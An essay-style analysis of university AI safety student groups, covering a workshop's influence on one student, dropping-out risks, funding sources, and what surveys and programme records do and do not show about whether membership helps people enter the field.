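A group that makes it feel normal to read alignment papers after work can make more drastic choices feel normal too. *Are we cooked?* (2026) is a Carnegie Mellon student's account of a weekend workshop that the MIT and Harvard groups held in March 2026. On the flight there, the student wrote down their existing views, including a strong dislike of AI companies and a belief that students shouldn't drop out. After one day, they thought that working at OpenAI might be acceptable for someone with good intentions. Only one of the next day's talks came from academia, and the student, who wants an academic career, hadn't expected so much pushback against that path. They felt "alone" for a couple of days afterwards and learned that others who attend these workshops do too.

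The student still planned to go to graduate school. Their other views changed, perhaps partly because of good arguments and partly because of two days of little sleep and like-minded company. Writing down one's views beforehand is a good habit because it makes such changes visible. Rereading the list a month later with a friend outside the field would be even better.

Leaving university is the most serious version of this risk. In the comments on Yixiong and Parv's post, the Chicago organiser reported that three students there had dropped out, and thought that those most serious about having an impact before very powerful AI arrives tend to drop out. Kairos reports that many more people are now making "highly risky" moves into AI safety, such as dropping out or leaving well-paid jobs. It links this to a stronger sense of urgency, and cites the faster results as one reason it is putting more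 money into student groups. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

None of these accounts shows a group telling anyone to leave. But people who left and succeeded are easier to find than people who left and failed, and a friend who admires the decision won't have to live with its consequences. It is safer to get a job or funded place first, ask for a leave of absence instead of withdrawing, and discuss the decision with someone who has no connection to AI safety.

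Outsiders have worried about student groups for years. A July 2023 Washington Post article reported that groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half, that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent, and that student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said the movement had "hijacked" the conversation, and other critics said it drew attention away from existing harms such as racist algorithms. Paul Edwards, who co-taught a Stanford class on human extinction, complained of an "alternate universe" in which online forums replaced expert review. The founder of Stanford's group had indeed written that it would avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors".

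Open Philanthropy replied in a forum comment that the half billion was its total spending on AI over eight years, and that under 5% of it had gone to student activities. The $80,000 was for someone who took a year out to organise full-time in an expensive city, and most organisers received much less. One typical group's budget was about $7,500, mostly for food, books and an annual retreat. Open Philanthropy also argued that work on present harms and work on catastrophic ones support each other. The reply largely refutes the idea that student organisers were getting rich, but it doesn't answer Edwards.

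The funding has since become more modest, at least for undergraduates. In 2025 Kairos offered new groups an initial $500, followed by a budget for expenses, and offered stipends only to selected graduate students. Edwards's complaint is also weaker at Georgia Tech, where at least six faculty members have promised to contribute to a planned research centre. However, only one academic spoke at the 2026 workshop, which suggests that his complaint still has some merit.

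Recent reporting has covered the wider movement's politics and money more than student groups. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". A student who hopes to work in the US government may therefore want to know how closely a group is tied to effective altruism before taking a visible role in it.

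Kairos now funds most university groups in place of Open Philanthropy, but it still depends heavily on money from Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million across AI safety in 2025, nearly seven times as much as the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. For 2026 it expects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from Longview, which would lower the ratio to about three to one.

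Much of this wealth depends on AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that the main donors are heavily exposed.

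Ordinary members have less to fear from such a crash than their organisers do. The free dinners and retreats might stop, but a small group can still read papers together without funding. Someone who has left a degree or a job expecting to live on AI safety grants would be in much more trouble.

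## How far membership helps people enter the field

Many people who work in AI safety credit a student group with getting them into the field. Nobody knows how many would have entered it anyway, because the available surveys and programme records mostly cover people who succeeded. Groups probably do help some members, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how many.

### What people in the field credit

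In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, mainly inviting those whose careers it expected to do an unusual amount of good. Most were involved or interested in longtermism, the effort to make the far future go well, which includes much of AI safety. Respondents first named, without a list to choose from, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organisations, authors and meeting places. Open Philanthropy gave one point for "slightly helped", three for "helped" and ten for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance.

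Local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when people answered without a list, but fourth or seventh when people answered from one. Open Philanthropy suspects that a list makes people more likely to answer based on whether they like an organisation instead of whether it helped them. That seems a good reason to trust the unprompted answers more, though Open Philanthropy recommends giving all its measures about equal weight.

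The groups were also unusual. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that respondents mentioned 66 groups, nearly all of them effective altruism groups, with a few on specific topics such as AI safety. University groups received 64% of the groups' points, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%. These universities admit students who were likely to do well anyway, and their groups had existed for longer than most. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the group they credited. The respondents' experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens to someone who goes to a monthly meetup.

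When respondents could also name individuals, they gave individuals about 30% of the credit and groups and discussion forums together about 10%. This may understate what groups do, since someone who met a mentor at a group's dinner may well have credited the mentor. But Rose describes the results as "primarily data about success stories", with little on people who set out to do this work and gave up. Most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018.

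Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people. Bergal (2026) reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 25% put a university group among their top four influences, compared with 20% for 80,000 Hours and 12% for effective altruism conferences. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative draws on this survey when it says that university groups were the most common career influence on people working on catastrophic risks. The ranking is correct, but some respondents were promising newcomers who weren't yet doing such work.

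The ranking also depends on how Bergal's team sorted the answers. It counted all university groups as one item but listed authors separately. Six authors, of whom Eliezer Yudkowsky was mentioned most, got a total of 101 mentions, compared with 82 for university groups. If the team had grouped the authors too, books and blogs could easily have been the most common influence. This doesn't prove that reading matters more, because some respondents may have named several authors.

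Bergal acknowledges other problems with the survey. Her team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and respondents knew that the survey came from a funder of many of those organisations. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism.

Bergal also asked nine people how they got into their current work. Their accounts are more useful for understanding how a group helps. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, joined seven to ten Harvard students who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He says the students around him made sure he applied for things, including the training camp that led to his first internship. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat and now works there. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI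 governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks friends from Oxford's effective altruism group led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner.

Bergal chose these people because they succeeded, so their stories don't show how often this happens. The stories do suggest that membership often helped because a particular person said "apply for this". Brewer's estimate also suggests that a group can save half a year for someone who would have entered the field anyway.

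### What programme records show

Kairos (2026) reported in September that about 80 of its past participants had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for participants who now had such jobs, and staff checked each result by hand. Kairos calls the estimate conservative, which is plausible because such a search will miss some people.

Kairos doesn't report its total number of participants, so the 80 could be 8% of them if there were 1,000, or under 3% if there were 3,000. Kairos concedes that it is hard to know what would have happened to the same people without its programmes. It still believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80, because many had dealt with no other AI safety programme and because of surveys taken before and after its own. The first reason is fairly weak, since someone keen enough to find Kairos might have found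 BlueDot the following month.

The figure covers SPAR's research fellows and Pathfinder's organisers, so it doesn't measure group membership alone either. A student who only attends a group's weekly meetings may not be in Kairos's records.

Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to start making a difference, down from one to three years when Kairos began. By "most promising" it means roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% in Pathfinder, so the estimate isn't a good guide to how long a typical newcomer's savings would need to last.

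ML4Good runs intensive training camps. Its founder writes in *Best practices already exist* (2026) that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, and tells readers to discount the claim because it comes from the founder. That is 38%, about four times the share of Georgia Tech's accepted fellows who went on to placements, meaning paid fellowships or jobs in AI safety. The training may be very good, but people who give up their free time for a training camp are also more committed than people who sign up for a weekly discussion, and some of the alumni have had years to find work.

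The MATS alumni survey is more useful for showing what alumni think they gained. Of the 123 who chose to respond, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS (2026) nonetheless writes in its summary that connections and résumés "dominate" and that alumni named skill less often, which is true only if the connections, résumé and reference answers are added together.

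The summary has no named author, and its debugging notes suggest that an AI system did much of the analysis. It also lists 94% of respondents from one recent cohort as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at frontier labs, which looks like a coding error. The simple counts of what alumni credited are probably safe to use, but the employment rates aren't.

The counts suggest that a local group can give a newcomer only part of what MATS does. Local groups can introduce people to one another, and good ones can teach some skills, but they usually can't offer a known name on a résumé or a reference from an established researcher.

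### The weaker result from British Columbia

Two students started an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2024, hoping to get one to three others excited about the subject. About 50 people took part in its programmes in the first year, and more than 150 joined its Slack. Lucy and Josh's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* also describes a survey of career intentions before and after an introductory course, which few groups have published.

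Participants rated, on a scale from one to five, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered after the first session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered after the last. The median was 3.5 both times.

Even the small rise may not be real. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match each person's two ratings. If the final 16 were all among the original 22, and the six missing at the end had started with an average of about 2.7, the overall average would have risen from 3.41 to 3.69 without anyone changing their mind. The people who dropped out were quite likely less keen to begin with.

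Josh had expected more because he thought students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments about AI risk might redirect many of them. He now suspects that the jobs seemed out of reach, that some students needed a secure income, and that people often take months or years to absorb the arguments. UBC also had few interested academics and no well-placed alumni to point to. The group twice invited participants to do short research projects. Nobody did one the first time, and two people turned up the second time.

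About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders guess that the group influenced at least some of their decisions to do so. Lucy and Josh conclude that organising a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans". Their evidence comes from one course at one university, and comparing stated intentions over seven weeks could miss people who are persuaded a year later. It is still more informative than a testimonial because it includes people who weren't persuaded.

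Organising helped the founders, who say it was their way into the field. Lucy spent part of the year on a research fellowship in London. Their experience, like that of the organisers in the 2020 survey, suggests that running a group may help a career more than attending one. Perhaps, though, the people who volunteer to run groups would have entered the field anyway.

### Why members could do better even if groups did nothing

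That last possibility is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that exists because the people who join were already more likely to succeed. It can be very large. Suppose 1,000 students have heard of AI safety. Of these, 200 are keen and each has a 20% chance of a placement, while the other 800 are mildly curious and each has a 2.5% chance. A group opens on campus and changes nobody's chances. Most of the keen students join, but few of the others do.

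| | Keen | Curious | Placements | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the group | 160 | 40 | 32 + 1 = 33 | 16.5% |
| Did not join | 40 | 760 | 8 + 19 = 27 | 3.4% |

Members are nearly five times as likely to get a placement, although the group did not improve their chances. A funder that surveyed the 60 successful students would find that 33 (55%) had been members. Many would sincerely say that the group mattered, because they met their friends and heard about their fellowship there. They could not know that they would have heard about the fellowship somewhere else.

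Comparing keen members with keen non-members would solve the problem in this example, since both have a 20% chance. In practice, nobody has a reliable measure of keenness, and organisers tend to notice it only in the people who turn up.

People asked years later how they got their job also tend to remember the events that seem to have led to it and forget the others. In a sample of 50 responses to the 2020 survey, about 20% of people named one organisation, author or meeting place among the main influences on their lives, then chose a different one as more important when they saw the list. Memory errors could also make groups look less helpful than they are, for instance if someone forgets that a group member first told them about a programme.

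### A fairer comparison

A group that turns applicants away can estimate how much it helps its members far better than by surveying its successes, and with little extra work. Suppose 60 people apply for 30 places, and the organisers score every application and accept the top 30. The applicants ranked 26th to 30th get in and those ranked 31st to 35th don't, but the two sets are nearly the same in ability, and all ten people were keen enough to apply. A year or two later, the organisers can trace all ten and count how many in each set have found positions in the field. If those who just got in did clearly better, the group probably helped them. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

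Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff works best when scores are a poor guide to who will do well, because luck then largely decides who lands just above it. MATS's data suggest this is often the case. Applicants' scores on a coding test predicted whether they got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since only people who got in have ratings.

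The main obstacle is sample size. If 10% of rejected applicants get placements and membership doubles that to 20%, a study would need about 200 people on each side of the admission cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each group had five people on each side, the study would have to pool results from 40 groups. A study of a more common outcome would need fewer people. For example, if membership raised the share of people still spending time on AI safety after six months from 30% to 50%, about 90 people on each side would be enough.

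Rejected applicants may join another group or take an online course, which would make the group that rejected them look less useful than it is. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest might succeed without any group, and the weakest might not benefit from one.

Drawing lots among borderline applicants would be cleaner still, because organisers couldn't quietly let in the ones they liked. A group that accepts everyone could draw lots for something scarcer, such as places at a retreat. Many organisers would dislike this, but when they can't tell which of two applicants is better, they are already choosing more or less at random.

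Student organisers rarely have time to follow up rejected applicants. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants who consent to be included, and hopes to use it to track the effects of field-building programmes. If the database records who narrowly missed a place, it could make this kind of study fairly easy.

### Online communities and isolation

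Respondents to the 2023 survey named online communities as influences less often than university groups. Among their top four influences, 4% named LessWrong and 3% named the Effective Altruism Forum. No Discord server or Slack workspace was among the commonly named influences. These figures may understate the forums' influence, because someone who found AI safety through an essay on LessWrong may have credited its author instead. Eleven percent named Yudkowsky's writing, much of which is on LessWrong.

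Bergal speculates that people who had engaged with the subject abstractly online start to take a career change seriously when they meet others at a similar stage, especially in person. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that university groups put more effort into each member. An organiser who has had dinner with someone is far more likely to tell them about a deadline than a stranger is on a server with thousands of members.

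Some online communities do produce serious work. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a Discord server, and its volunteers went on to train and publicly release large language models. Presumably many more people read a few messages and left, so its record, like the testimonials, mostly reflects those who stayed. Still, EleutherAI's example suggests that newcomers should look for servers with projects they can join. Hackathons such as Apart Research's have a similar advantage over general chat servers, because participants finish with work they can show.

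Kaufman says that without Harvard's group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do, and he made most of his close friends there. That support and friendship were a real benefit even if he would have ended up in the same job without the group. Independent researchers, who have no colleagues, may need company even more than students do, but his experience as an undergraduate is weak evidence about whether a group would provide it for them.

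### Other routes and growing competition

Joining a group is one of several ways into the field, and people often combine them. Marius Hobbhahn, whose starter pack tells newcomers to find others, did safety research on a grant alongside his doctorate in machine learning. He paused the doctorate, went through MATS and founded Apollo Research. He credits early acquaintances who took AI safety seriously, but also says Apollo wouldn't exist without the grants and MATS. Max Nadeau learned practical machine learning from a researcher he met as a student at Harvard. A conversation at a retreat then led to a teaching post at a training camp, an internship and a job.

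Research with a professor probably prepares a student for a technical fellowship better than a discussion group does. In MATS's data, a record of publications was the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. MATS also found that selection was more strongly linked to references from AI safety organisations than to any other type of reference. A professor can help a student publish and can write a reference, though perhaps not as part of an AI safety organisation. But students often need to find a willing professor first, and a group's members may know who is approachable. UBC's new organisers plan to list research openings at the university that would prepare members for programmes such as SPAR.

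Groups may be most useful for finding out what exists. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran a survey. A former organiser of that survey recalls, in a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that was already available. This estimate is from memory and very wide, but even 20% is a lot of people. A website such as AISafety.com can make some of this help easier to find, but only for people who know to look for the site.

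In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering the field as their most complicated career change. A student reading group is unlikely to help experienced professionals much. They would probably gain more from talking to people who had moved into the field from law or operations.

Whichever route people take, they now face more competition than the survey respondents did. Applications to SPAR more than doubled in six months. Many of the additional applications were weak, but Kairos says strong applications have also increased, though more slowly. MATS had 878 applicants for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026. It made about 120 offers for the tenth cohort, or about one for every 18 applicants. A group that helped its members enter the field in 2021 might therefore place far fewer of them today,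 even if it teaches the same things.

Some people doubt that training more junior researchers makes sense. One commenter on Bergal's post guesses that half of those who start seriously in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research. Another replies that most of the benefit people bring to AI safety comes from work other than research, such as helping others understand the risks. The first commenter agrees that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

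The objection is serious for a newcomer whose only plan is to become a junior technical researcher. Kairos itself argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage was of generalists who can run projects and organisations, and it has since started a residency for them. Running a small reading group would be one way to try that kind of work.
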